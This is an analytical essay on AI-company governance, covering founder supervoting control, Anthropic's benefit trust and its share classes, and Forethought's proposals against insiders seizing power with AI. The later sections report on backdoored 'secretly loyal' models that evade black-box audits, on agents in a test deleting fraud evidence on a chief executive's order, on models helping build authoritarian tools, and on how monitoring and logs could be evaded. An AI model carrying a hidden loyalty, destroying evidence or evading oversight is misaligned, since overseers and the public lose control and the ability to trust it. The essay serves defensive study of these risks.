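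SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, because the company's charter lets only Class B holders remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Boards at other dual-class companies typically keep the formal power to remove a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Officials who oversee public pension funds in California and New York complained that Musk could be fired only if he voted against himself (Fortune, 2026).

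Alphabet's board considers "integrity" and "strength of character" when it chooses nominees for director, which is a mild form of personal screening. But Page and Brin are nominees themselves, and their votes are enough to elect the whole board.

### What other shareholders can do

Many other shareholders have asked for change. At Meta's 2026 meeting, a proposal to end the dual-class structure won 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. Since Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes, more than two-thirds of the votes cast by everyone else must have supported it. A similar proposal at Alphabet won 31%, or an estimated 96% excluding insiders' votes. Both proposals failed, and they were only requests to the board.

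Ordinary shareholders might not remove a dangerous founder even if they had the votes. They have an obvious interest in getting more votes for themselves, but they are less united about a company's conduct. A human rights proposal at Meta in 2025 won just over 46% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg, according to ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026). That was unusually high for such a proposal, but the proposal would have failed even without his votes.

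SpaceX's shareholders will struggle to make a proposal. The company's bylaws require them to own 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, and to have held them for six months. They must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes, which means asking Musk, because all the other shareholders together have less than 18%.

Unhappy investors can sell, which pushes down the share price. This reduces the founder's wealth and makes shares less useful for paying staff, but the founder keeps voting control. SpaceX's shares had fallen by nearly a third by the end of July 2026, and Musk was still just as hard to remove.

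### Loyalty suits in Delaware and Texas

Directors, executives and controlling shareholders who use their power over a company owe it a duty of loyalty. This duty mainly forbids them from enriching themselves at the company's expense, though directors and executives also breach it if they knowingly cause the company to break the law. Cruelty does not breach the duty, but hiding a failed safety test might, especially if the law required the company to report it.

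Courts have sometimes used this duty to restrain a controller. Conrad Black controlled the newspaper company Hollinger International with about 73% of the votes and 30% of the shares. In 2003 a committee of its directors found that he and others had received millions of dollars in unauthorised payments. Black, who denied wrongdoing, agreed to step down as chief executive and help the board look for a buyer. He then negotiated a separate sale of his controlling stake and changed the bylaws to stop the board from acting. In 2004 a Delaware judge blocked the sale and struck down the new bylaws.

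This is the most encouraging precedent for a board that wants to act against a founder. But Black had broken a written agreement, and the dispute was about money, which judges are used to handling. Delaware courts can also remove a director who has breached the duty of loyalty in bad faith, if nothing else would prevent irreparable harm to the company. But they cannot transfer the founder's votes, so the founder could still fill the empty seat with an ally.

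Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, and Texas, where SpaceX is registered, both made such suits harder in 2025. In Delaware, a controller's deal with the company used to be fully protected from a fairness review only if independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had both approved it. Now either approval is enough for most deals, although buyouts of the other shareholders still need both. Delaware also now lets shareholders demand little more than formal records, such as board minutes, before they sue. This second change may matter more for vetting, because evidence that a founder lied about a safety test is more likely to be in emails than in such records.

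Texas went further by letting listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before they can sue executives or directors on the company's behalf, and SpaceX chose the maximum. Funds run by Antonio Gracias together own enough to qualify, but SpaceX expected him to take one of the board seats that Musk controls. Richard Tornetta, by contrast, owned nine Tesla shares when he challenged Musk's $56 billion pay package in Delaware. A judge cancelled the package in 2024, and the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025.

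A shareholder who gets to court in Texas must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. SpaceX's bylaws also rule out class actions and juries. SpaceX concedes that courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms. Its charter lets Musk run competing businesses, so moving AI research to another of his companies would not in itself be disloyal.

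### Exchanges, regulators and lenders

Stock exchanges normally require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to let independent committees choose board nominees and set executives' pay. Nasdaq exempts any company in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors from these rules. SpaceX plans to use some of these exemptions. So the rules on independence are weakest at companies whose boards have the least power to resist the chief executive. An exchange could delist a company that broke its remaining rules, but that would mostly hurt the other shareholders, who would find it harder to sell their shares.

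The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, can go further and ask a court to bar someone from running any public company if they have committed securities fraud and their conduct shows that they are unfit. In 2018 it sought such a bar against Musk, alleging that he had misled investors by posting that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations. He paid a $20 million penalty and gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years, but remained chief executive.

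The SEC's job is to ensure that investors get accurate information. The SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026) describes a typical case, over an alleged failure to disclose a large holding of Twitter shares on time. The agency would have few grounds to act against a founder who was open with investors about a reckless AI project. Even if it barred a founder from office, he would keep his votes and could pick his successor.

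Lenders have some power over companies that need their money. A loan agreement could let them demand repayment if a court found that the chief executive had committed fraud. Loan agreements more often let lenders demand repayment when control of a company changes, which can make it more expensive to remove a controlling owner.

SpaceX is also in a good position to ignore its lenders. It had about $29 billion of long-term debt in March 2026 and expected to have about $90 billion in cash after selling shares. Musk's personal lenders can't gain his extra votes, since a Class B share generally becomes a Class A share if he pledges it as security for a loan.

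### Government customers

The American government can cancel SpaceX's contracts without notice, bar it from new ones and revoke its security clearances. Federal law also requires contractors to have "a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics", so officials could consider a founder's misconduct without a new statute.

The government might need SpaceX's rockets, though. During a public quarrel with Musk in June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Pentagon and NASA. The episode suggests that government purchasing is a poor way to enforce a judgement of character, because the threat came from a political dispute and the government depended too heavily on SpaceX to carry it out.

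Meta and Alphabet are less exposed to such threats because they earn most of their money from advertising.

### The case for founder control

Founders say extra votes let them make investments that take years to pay off. According to a report on Webull, Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that he needed control to "focus on long term", meaning five to ten years. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, points to decade-long bets by Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders that succeeded, but also to many cases in which extra votes protected failing managers.

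Studies of share prices give the defence limited support. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, found that American dual-class companies tended to be worth more when insiders owned more of the company and less when insiders had more of the votes. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, found that dual-class companies began with higher valuations than comparable companies but tended to lose this lead within about a decade. This fits the idea that a founder's vision is most valuable early on. But founders who can persuade investors to accept weak voting rights may have unusually promising companies to begin with, which could also explain the higher early valuations.

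None of this evidence shows whether founder control makes AI safer. A careful founder with a majority of the votes could delay a profitable model for safety reasons, and investors could not overrule them. At OpenAI, by contrast, pressure from investors and staff defeated the board. Founder control therefore probably increases both the good that a good founder can do and the harm that a bad one can do. For people who worry mainly about the worst outcomes, the added harm matters more, particularly since nobody can reliably identify bad founders beforehand.

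### Expiry dates and conditions

The most common proposal is to make the extra votes expire. The shareholder proposals at Meta and Alphabet recommend phasing them out within seven years, and in 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors asked American exchanges to require the same limit for newly listed companies. Expiry does not require anyone to judge the founder. But the founder would keep full control for up to seven years, which is a long time in AI.

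Expiry would also affect these founders differently. With one vote per share, Zuckerberg would fall from 61% of the votes to about 13%, and Page and Brin from 52.7% to less than 11%. Musk would still have about 46%. Alphabet's shareholders cast 91% of their votes in 2026, and with a similar turnout at SpaceX, 46% would be just enough to win a vote. SpaceX would also have to abolish the Class B holders' right to elect most of the directors.

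The main obstacle is that founders would have to agree. At SpaceX, Class B holders can veto any change to their own rights. Investors have more influence before a company goes public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to go public with five classes of common stock. Before a listing, investors could also ask for a narrower clause that would remove a founder's extra votes if a court found that the founder had deceived the board or a safety regulator.

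Governments could instead refuse to buy AI from any developer whose independent directors cannot suspend its chief executive. A standing rule that applied to every supplier would be harder to abuse than a threat against one company. But a developer that did not need the contracts could ignore the rule.

A licence condition would be harder to avoid, and it could apply to existing owners without their consent, much as bank regulators can suspend an unfit owner's votes. SpaceX already needs licences from the Federal Communications Commission for its satellites, and the law lets the commission consider an applicant's character. The commission has occasionally used this power, as when the broadcaster RKO General lost its Boston television licence in the early 1980s because it had not been candid with the commission about misconduct by its parent company.

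The RKO dispute lasted more than a decade, and the commission would probably hesitate to cut off millions of satellite internet customers because of something Musk had done at xAI. A separate licence for training large models would let a regulator stop the dangerous activity and leave the rest of the company alone, but American law does not yet require one.

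## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to choose four of the company's seven directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they have less reason than an investor or founder to protect a profitable but dangerous leader. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, the founders have enough votes to choose all or most of the directors. But Anthropic's founders also gained new voting power when the company went public in November 2026.

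### What the trust can and cannot do

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on why this might matter. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Elon Musk when he offered to buy the company in 2022, Gadinis says, they would have had to sell because the price was so high. The public benefit form is meant to let directors refuse such a buyer.

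Anthropic's 2023 account of the design, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explains that directors normally answer only to shareholders. Anthropic created the trust so that most directors would also answer to people whose job is to consider the public's interests.

The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove its four directors. It also receives advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under the company's share prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, though directors they choose might. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) therefore overstates the trust's direct power when it describes the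 trust as able to stop company decisions.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. It wanted people with "thoughtfulness, strong character" and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and three leaders of charitable organisations: Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil "Buddy" Shah.

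*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees now choose their successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before making an appointment. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, Anthropic described the process as selection by the existing trustees "in consultation with Anthropic".

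Only Shah remains of the original five trustees. By October, Cuéllar was no longer listed and one of the five places was empty. Lichtenberg names the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. Two of the four trustees had served for less than five months. New trustees have had little time to learn whom to believe inside the company, though they may bring a fresh view.

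Anthropic has explained these appointments mostly by citing the appointees' expertise. It pointed to Fontaine's experience in government, and when Bernanke joined, its president, Daniela Amodei, said his judgement would help the company respond to AI's economic effects.

### Directors the trust has elected

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026, by Zinner's account. Its known appointments are:

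- Jay Kreps, a software executive who left the board in May 2026 after about two years
- Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix
- Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors
- Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis

Anthropic did not announce who had appointed Liddell, but loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, infers that the trust did. When Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority.

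They held that majority for less than two months. Kreps's resignation left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who chairs the board; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The seat was still empty in late October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees gave up much of the advantage the design was meant to provide by leaving the seat empty.

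There is no public record of the trust removing a director.

### Whether anyone assesses the chief executive

Neither the trustees nor the directors appear to formally assess the chief executive's character. Anthropic's 2023 account says the board selects and oversees the chief executive, but mentions character only as a quality the company sought in the first trustees. Its example of what the trust might do is to make sure that leaders have incentives to test new models for catastrophic risks and to protect those models from theft.

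The trust is therefore mainly a structural check, although it began with some personal screening of the people who run it. Its directors could still ask for a background check on a new chief executive or an outside investigation of a sitting one.

### What the public offering changed

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes for the first time, to protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, sets out five classes of stock:

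| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | A majority of the directors | No |

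The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can fill those seats whatever other shareholders want. The founders own roughly a tenth of the company, judging by the share counts Lichtenberg reports. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but this would not weaken their hold on the Class F share.

This is still less power than Musk has at SpaceX. No single founder controls the Class F share. If a majority of the seven cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

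The offering also came with a limit on the trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, one of the trust's four seats belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust wants to fill that seat, or remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote.

This matters because four of seven seats is the smallest possible majority, and the trust can freely fill only three, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That seems right for a dispute over the designated seat, but not if all four of the trust's directors already agree with the trustees.

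### Changing or ending the trust

The 2023 design could be changed in three ways. The trustees could agree changes with the board or with the other shareholders, or a large enough supermajority of shareholders could impose them without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to increase as the trust gained power. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company as outside lawyers, present the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as an attempt to fine-tune corporate governance.

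Critics disagree about whether shareholders should have this power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critical essay, argues that Anthropic has not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders dislike. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, regard the same provision as a sensible "kill switch". They worry more about trustees who cannot be stopped, because investors did not choose them and they can sacrifice investors' money.

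The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to give independent directors, who chose their own successors, the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the distributor permanent rights in Israel and the territories it controls.

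*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports Fried's view that the threat of removal would make Anthropic's trustees more moderate. If so, the trust may not be a reliable way to remove a dangerous leader, because trustees who back down whenever investors strongly object would probably also back down over a popular chief executive.

Fried was speaking before the terms of the public offering were known. If the supermajority rule still applies and counts the founders' 50.1%, investors cannot use it to abolish the trust without the founders' help. The founders would need only some of the investors, with about a third of the remaining votes if the threshold is two-thirds, or about 70% if it is 85%. The extra votes that protect the founders from investors might therefore also make it easier for the founders to abolish the trust themselves.

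### Other criticisms and Anthropic's replies

In early October, shortly before the offering, loops noted that neither the agreement governing the trust nor a separate voting agreement, which might have restricted whom the trust could appoint, was public. An earlier charter had also required either 61% of directors or the investors' representative to approve certain matters, and the list of those matters was secret. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so the trust's four could not have decided those matters alone. The latest charter that loops examined no longer contained this rule.

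The objection that Anthropic chose the first trustees is weaker, because somebody had to choose them and most have now left. Anthropic's choice may still have a lasting effect, since trustees tend to choose successors they know and respect, and the company can comment on those choices. Mowshowitz complains that the result looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. None of the four current trustees is known mainly for AI safety research.

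Another weakness is that trustees depend on Anthropic for most of what they know about it. At OpenAI, outside directors learned of problems partly because employees approached them. Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company because they do not sit on the board, and several have demanding jobs elsewhere. Their right to advance notice covers particular transactions and would not reveal that an executive had misled colleagues. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which might help, but their task is to examine its AI systems.

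Anthropic called the trust's design an experiment in 2023, said it was not ready to offer it as an example to others, and defended the amendment rules by saying that few such arrangements work perfectly the first time. It also expected the trust to concentrate on rare, extreme events, because it thought safety and commercial success usually support each other. That is a reasonable defence of not interfering in ordinary business, but it means years of quiet cooperation would be poor evidence of how the trust would perform in a crisis. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

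### Whether it would have withstood the pressure on OpenAI

Nobody is known to have tried to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, so any comparison with OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss its own in 2023 is inference. Stokel-Walker asks who at Anthropic would get to say no if commercial interests and the mission conflicted. The answer probably depends on where the pressure came from.

Anthropic looks better prepared for pressure from investors. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering, but their shares carry no general votes. Anthropic also expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, so it would not need emergency funding from a new investor in the week after a dismissal. Employees of a listed company can eventually sell their shares on the open market, whereas many at OpenAI were waiting for a single investment firm to buy theirs.

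Suppliers could still use their contracts to influence Anthropic. Zinner reports that the company has about $900 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and that its contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not. No evidence shows that any supplier has used those rights to influence who runs the company.

The trust offers much less protection against a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, and rival developers would be eager to hire them. The trustees could refuse to give in and replace any of their own directors who resigned, but filling the designated seat might require a vote by the same employees. The trustees' lack of a financial stake would not help much if they had to choose between reinstating a chief executive and losing most of the staff.

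Suppose the trustees concluded that a future chief executive had hidden a failed safety test, and all the founders supported that person. If the trust's four directors agreed with the trustees, they could dismiss the chief executive by four votes to three. If the designated director disagreed, the trustees could remove that director for misconduct if they had grounds, but the board would then probably split three to three. The chief executive should not be able to break a tie about their own dismissal, but a tied vote would normally leave them in the job.

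The founders control three board seats, so they could keep the former chief executive on the board even after a dismissal. The trust would have a much better chance if most of the co-founders turned against the chief executive. The co-founders could then use the Class F share to replace directors who supported the chief executive, and employees would be less likely to see the dismissal as an attack by outsiders.

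## Plans to stop any insider from seizing power with AI

Directors may struggle to remove a dangerous chief executive even when they have the votes. The fullest case for structural checks is Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It covers how to prevent anyone in charge of advanced AI from using it to take over a country.

### How AI could help one person take power

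The report identifies three risk factors, one of which is AI that openly obeys a single leader. Leaders may want such AI without planning a coup. A chief executive might reject extra ethical rules for AI systems that work as engineers because the rules slow the work down, and a president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. But the same systems could later carry out an order that human engineers or soldiers would have refused.

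An insider could also seize power by giving an AI system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated rules. Forethought thinks leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do this, because they control how the systems are made. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a loyalty that began inside one company might eventually reach systems that governments and armies rely on.

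The last is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a chief executive might demand a version without the usual safeguards or monitoring. Someone with sole access to AI that outperforms every human expert at strategy, hacking and weapons design would have an enormous advantage, even if every AI system elsewhere were trustworthy.

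Each of these makes the others easier. Openly obedient AI could help to create secretly loyal AI, for example, and a leader with exclusive access could hide both more easily. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario in which the chief executive of an AI company takes power with the help of the company's AI.

Nobody has publicly shown that a company deliberately gave a released model a secret loyalty. The closest known case is xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty as the agenda defines the term, because the definition requires intent, but the owner's opinions still shaped the answers without users being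 told.

Forethought also suspects that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. This is one of its better arguments for structural checks, because no personality test or background check could detect an intention someone has not yet formed.

### Obeying the law whoever gives the order

The most basic safeguard is to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse requests to break it, even from the head of the company that develops them. Developers would have to do this training, but governments could require it in the AI they buy. Because some dangerous acts may be legal, Forethought would also prohibit AI systems from specific acts, such as helping anyone get around a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI system.

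The rule would be hardest to apply in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court might disagree about what the law is. A leader could also use AI to write a persuasive justification for an illegal order. Forethought recommends testing military systems on many such cases before deployment. More speculatively, it suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave the response to any domestic uprising to human soldiers.

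Current models do not reliably put the law above orders. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a fictional chief executive ordered AI agents to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and of violence against an employee who had planned to report it. Some agents refused, and one recommended telling the authorities. Others recognised the evidence of serious crimes but deleted it anyway, and one explained that it had to comply with the chief executive's order. Better legal knowledge would not have helped these agents. Their developers would have needed to train them to obey the law over the chief executive.

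### Written rules against power grabs

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules relevant to insiders seizing power with AI. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution adds, in a passage quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

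OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the instructions given to a model. Its "root" rules override instructions from users, outside developers and even OpenAI's own system messages. The document also commits OpenAI to keeping humanity in control of AI and to preventing the use of its models for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerned other matters, such as how models should treat teenagers.

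These rules could stop an executive who only asks the released model for help. They are much weaker against an executive who can change them. Even if Claude refuses a request from Anthropic, the company can rewrite its document and train another model to follow the new version.

It is also uncertain who should decide what counts as illegitimate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This concern is fair, because a model that refused every order its maker considered illegitimate would limit politicians and rival companies but also give the maker considerable power over them.

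### Whether models follow these rules

The evidence on whether AI models comply with authoritarian requests is mixed and goes out of date quickly. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 requests based on methods that authoritarian governments have used. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

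All five models did badly when Hall presented the request as routine programming. They almost always helped, even though the surrounding code made the authoritarian purpose fairly obvious. GPT-5.4 fixed a fault in a database for scoring citizens' behaviour. Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to a system that gave worse answers to people it had identified as critics of the company. This weakness matters because an executive who wanted to misuse AI would probably divide the work into ordinary-looking tasks.

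Newer models seem to have improved. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic now uses the test both to train and to evaluate its models, and that Opus 4.8 did better. According to Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, Claude Fable 5 resisted 22 of 24 requests in a harder, multi-message version of the programming test, while the Chinese model GLM 5.2 resisted one of 21. But a model's score is less informative once its developer has trained it on the test. Free Systems calls for more scenarios that developers cannot see in advance.

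A larger study, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), covered power more generally. It gave 24 American and Chinese models 192 requests for help in taking power from somebody else, in settings ranging from workplaces to governments. On average the models refused 23.6% of these requests, compared with 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society.

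A low refusal rate is not necessarily a failure, since the requests involved no illegal or harmful methods. People legitimately take power from others when they win an election or a promotion. The pattern is mildly encouraging, because models were more cautious when more people stood to lose. They also refused somewhat more often when the person asking was already powerful, but this effect appeared only when the researchers pooled different kinds of request.

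The odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab were also roughly twice as high when the request came from an AI agent instead of a human. That could be useful if a leader gave orders through a workforce of AI systems. But Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a preliminary check on eight models suggested that reasoning makes refusals less common.

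Neither study tested requests from insiders, the situation that most worries Forethought. None of the requests in PowerBench came from the developer, and Hall acknowledges that tests of public models cannot show what someone with special access inside a company or government could get a model to do.

### Publishing the rules

Forethought wants every developer to publish a specification of how its models should behave, along with results showing how well they follow it. Where secrecy is necessary, as with military systems, the developer would give the full specification to several independent groups and publish a redacted one. Employees, customers and legislators could then object if a new version of the specification required models to favour the company's leaders.

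The developer has to write and publish the specification, so outsiders depend on the developer's honesty. OpenAI says that its public specification may leave out some details but is fully consistent with how it wants its models to behave. It also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the specification. Both statements are reasonable, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell an ordinary training failure from a deliberate exception.

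Publishing a model's specification would do little against a secret loyalty, which by definition is absent from it, and the specification might not cover a model that only executives use. Forethought therefore wants developers to disclose what their internal models can do and who uses them, as well as the rules for public products.

### Testing for secret loyalties

An audit for secret loyalties checks whether a model is serving someone it should not. Forethought proposes giving independent auditors access to the model's inner workings, its training data and code, and the history of changes to that code. If a company refused, its own staff could do the deeper checks while outsiders did what they could with less access. This arrangement would be much less reassuring if the person under suspicion ran the company.

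Most outside evaluators can only talk to a model and examine its answers, which researchers call black-box testing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers gave three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. The models behaved normally in most conversations. But when a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to do serious harm.

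The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations designed to bring it out. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the circumstances were wrong, and at most 1% of those about a different politician. An auditor who chatted with one of these models about ordinary subjects would have been very unlikely to notice the loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger tried five standard questioning techniques, collecting 30 answers from each model with each technique. They repeated this while assuming that the auditors knew different amounts:

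- that models can have hidden goals
- that models can have secret loyalties
- the circumstances in which this loyalty appears, but not whom it serves
- whom it serves, but not the circumstances

Across the first three situations, the techniques revealed the loyalty in none of the 450 answers from each model. When the auditors knew which politician to ask about, the techniques revealed it in 0% to 17% of answers, depending on the model and the technique.

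Auditors could do better than the last result suggests, because they can ask more than once and models without the loyalty produced no false alarms under these techniques. If each question had an independent 10% chance of revealing a loyalty, 30 questions would reveal it at least once about 96% of the time. An auditor at a frontier developer could also start by asking about obvious candidates, such as the chief executive and the largest shareholders.

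However, the loyalty was harder to find in three other models, whose training data contained a smaller share of planted examples. Even when the auditors knew who the politician was, no technique revealed the loyalty in more than one answer out of 30, and in one of these models, none revealed it.

An automated auditor called Petri, which uses one AI system to hold test conversations with another, could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones unless the auditors already knew both the politician and the circumstances. Even then, the smallest ordinary model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of the audits, more than any of the three main loyal models did. An auditor who found such an answer in a real model would need to check whether the model treated other politicians the same way.

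Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate how concerning each of 100 random conversations from the data was. When planted examples made up an eighth of the data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When they made up about 3%, three conversations got the highest rating, and one of them was planted. These numbers are tiny, but a single suspicious conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

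The experiment used small models with a crude loyalty, so it probably shows only roughly how audits would perform at a frontier developer. A company could give auditors tools for examining a model's internal workings, which this test did not try. But a more capable model might recognise the test, and its loyalty could take subtler forms than urging people to commit violence. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that people might disguise planted training data, and that someone who controls the training process could compromise the AI systems meant to monitor it.

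Banerjee (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. This seems plausible when the attacker is an outsider or a junior employee, who has to hide from the whole company. A chief executive who could choose the auditors and decide what they see would face a much easier task.

### Approval by several people

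Forethought proposes making it impossible for anyone to alter an important model alone. Several people would review all the code used to develop it, and separate teams would control different stages of training. Anyone wanting to use a version without safeguards would need permission from others. In the armed forces, a large group of autonomous weapons would act only on orders approved by several senior officials, and perhaps a court could veto those orders.

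Developers could also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model. This is a short code calculated from the numbers that make up the model, and changing any of those numbers would almost certainly change the code. If several people kept copies of the fingerprint, they could later check that nobody had tampered with the model since. This check would not reveal a secret loyalty that the model already had when the developers took the fingerprint.

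A developer's security team would have to run these controls and apply them to its own bosses. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that nobody, including executives, should get access to the training process just because of their rank. This helps only if the people who approve access are free to refuse it.

Automation could defeat the arrangement more completely. If AI systems wrote and reviewed the code and all obeyed the chief executive, the company could have many reviewers without any independent judgement. Forethought therefore wants human teams to keep control of different stages of development even when AI could do all the work. This would slow development, and the delay would grow as AI became faster than the people checking it.

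Approval rules also conflict with the way researchers work. Researchers often retrain copies of models for experiments, and any retraining might remove a safeguard. Requiring joint approval every time could slow research badly, but exempting experiments would leave a large gap. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has a good solution yet.

### Logs that executives cannot switch off

Refusals and live monitoring may miss a plan that someone spreads over many conversations, because each request can look like normal work, such as checking a computer network for weaknesses in order to protect it. Forethought recommends recording how people use powerful models and reviewing the records later, with information about each person's job. Requests that look harmless on any one day might look strange over a month, especially if they have nothing to do with the person's duties.

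The records should cover how much computing power people use as well as what they ask. An executive might conceal the purpose of a secret project, but running very large numbers of AI systems would take a lot of computing power, which is harder to hide.

Chief executives could ask to be exempt from monitoring, arguing that it slows them down or creates legal risks. The logs would restrain them only if somebody they cannot dismiss kept a copy and was told if recording stopped. An outside auditor could do this, as could a board committee with its own staff if the executive did not control the votes that elect the board. The logs would still be useless if nobody read them, or if the only reader was an AI system under the executive's control.

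Forethought also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This could warn others sooner than a monthly review would. But false alarms could expose employees' legitimate work to outsiders, and a plotter would try to avoid requests that plainly looked like a coup.

### Access for several branches of government

To prevent exclusive access, Forethought would share the strongest AI with several groups that could restrain one another. How widely it would share a system depends on what the system can do. Systems that are good at political strategy would usually be available to many people, including every major party. Hacking abilities would go first to those who defend important networks, under close supervision. Weapons research would stay restricted, but both the legislature and the executive branch would oversee it.

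Legislators and courts would need their own technical staff to use this access. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the US executive branch has good reason to look for AI that secretly favours a company or a foreign power, but no such reason to look for AI that favours the executive branch itself. All the institutions now able to evaluate frontier models belong to that branch. Congress could fill the gap by hiring its own evaluators.

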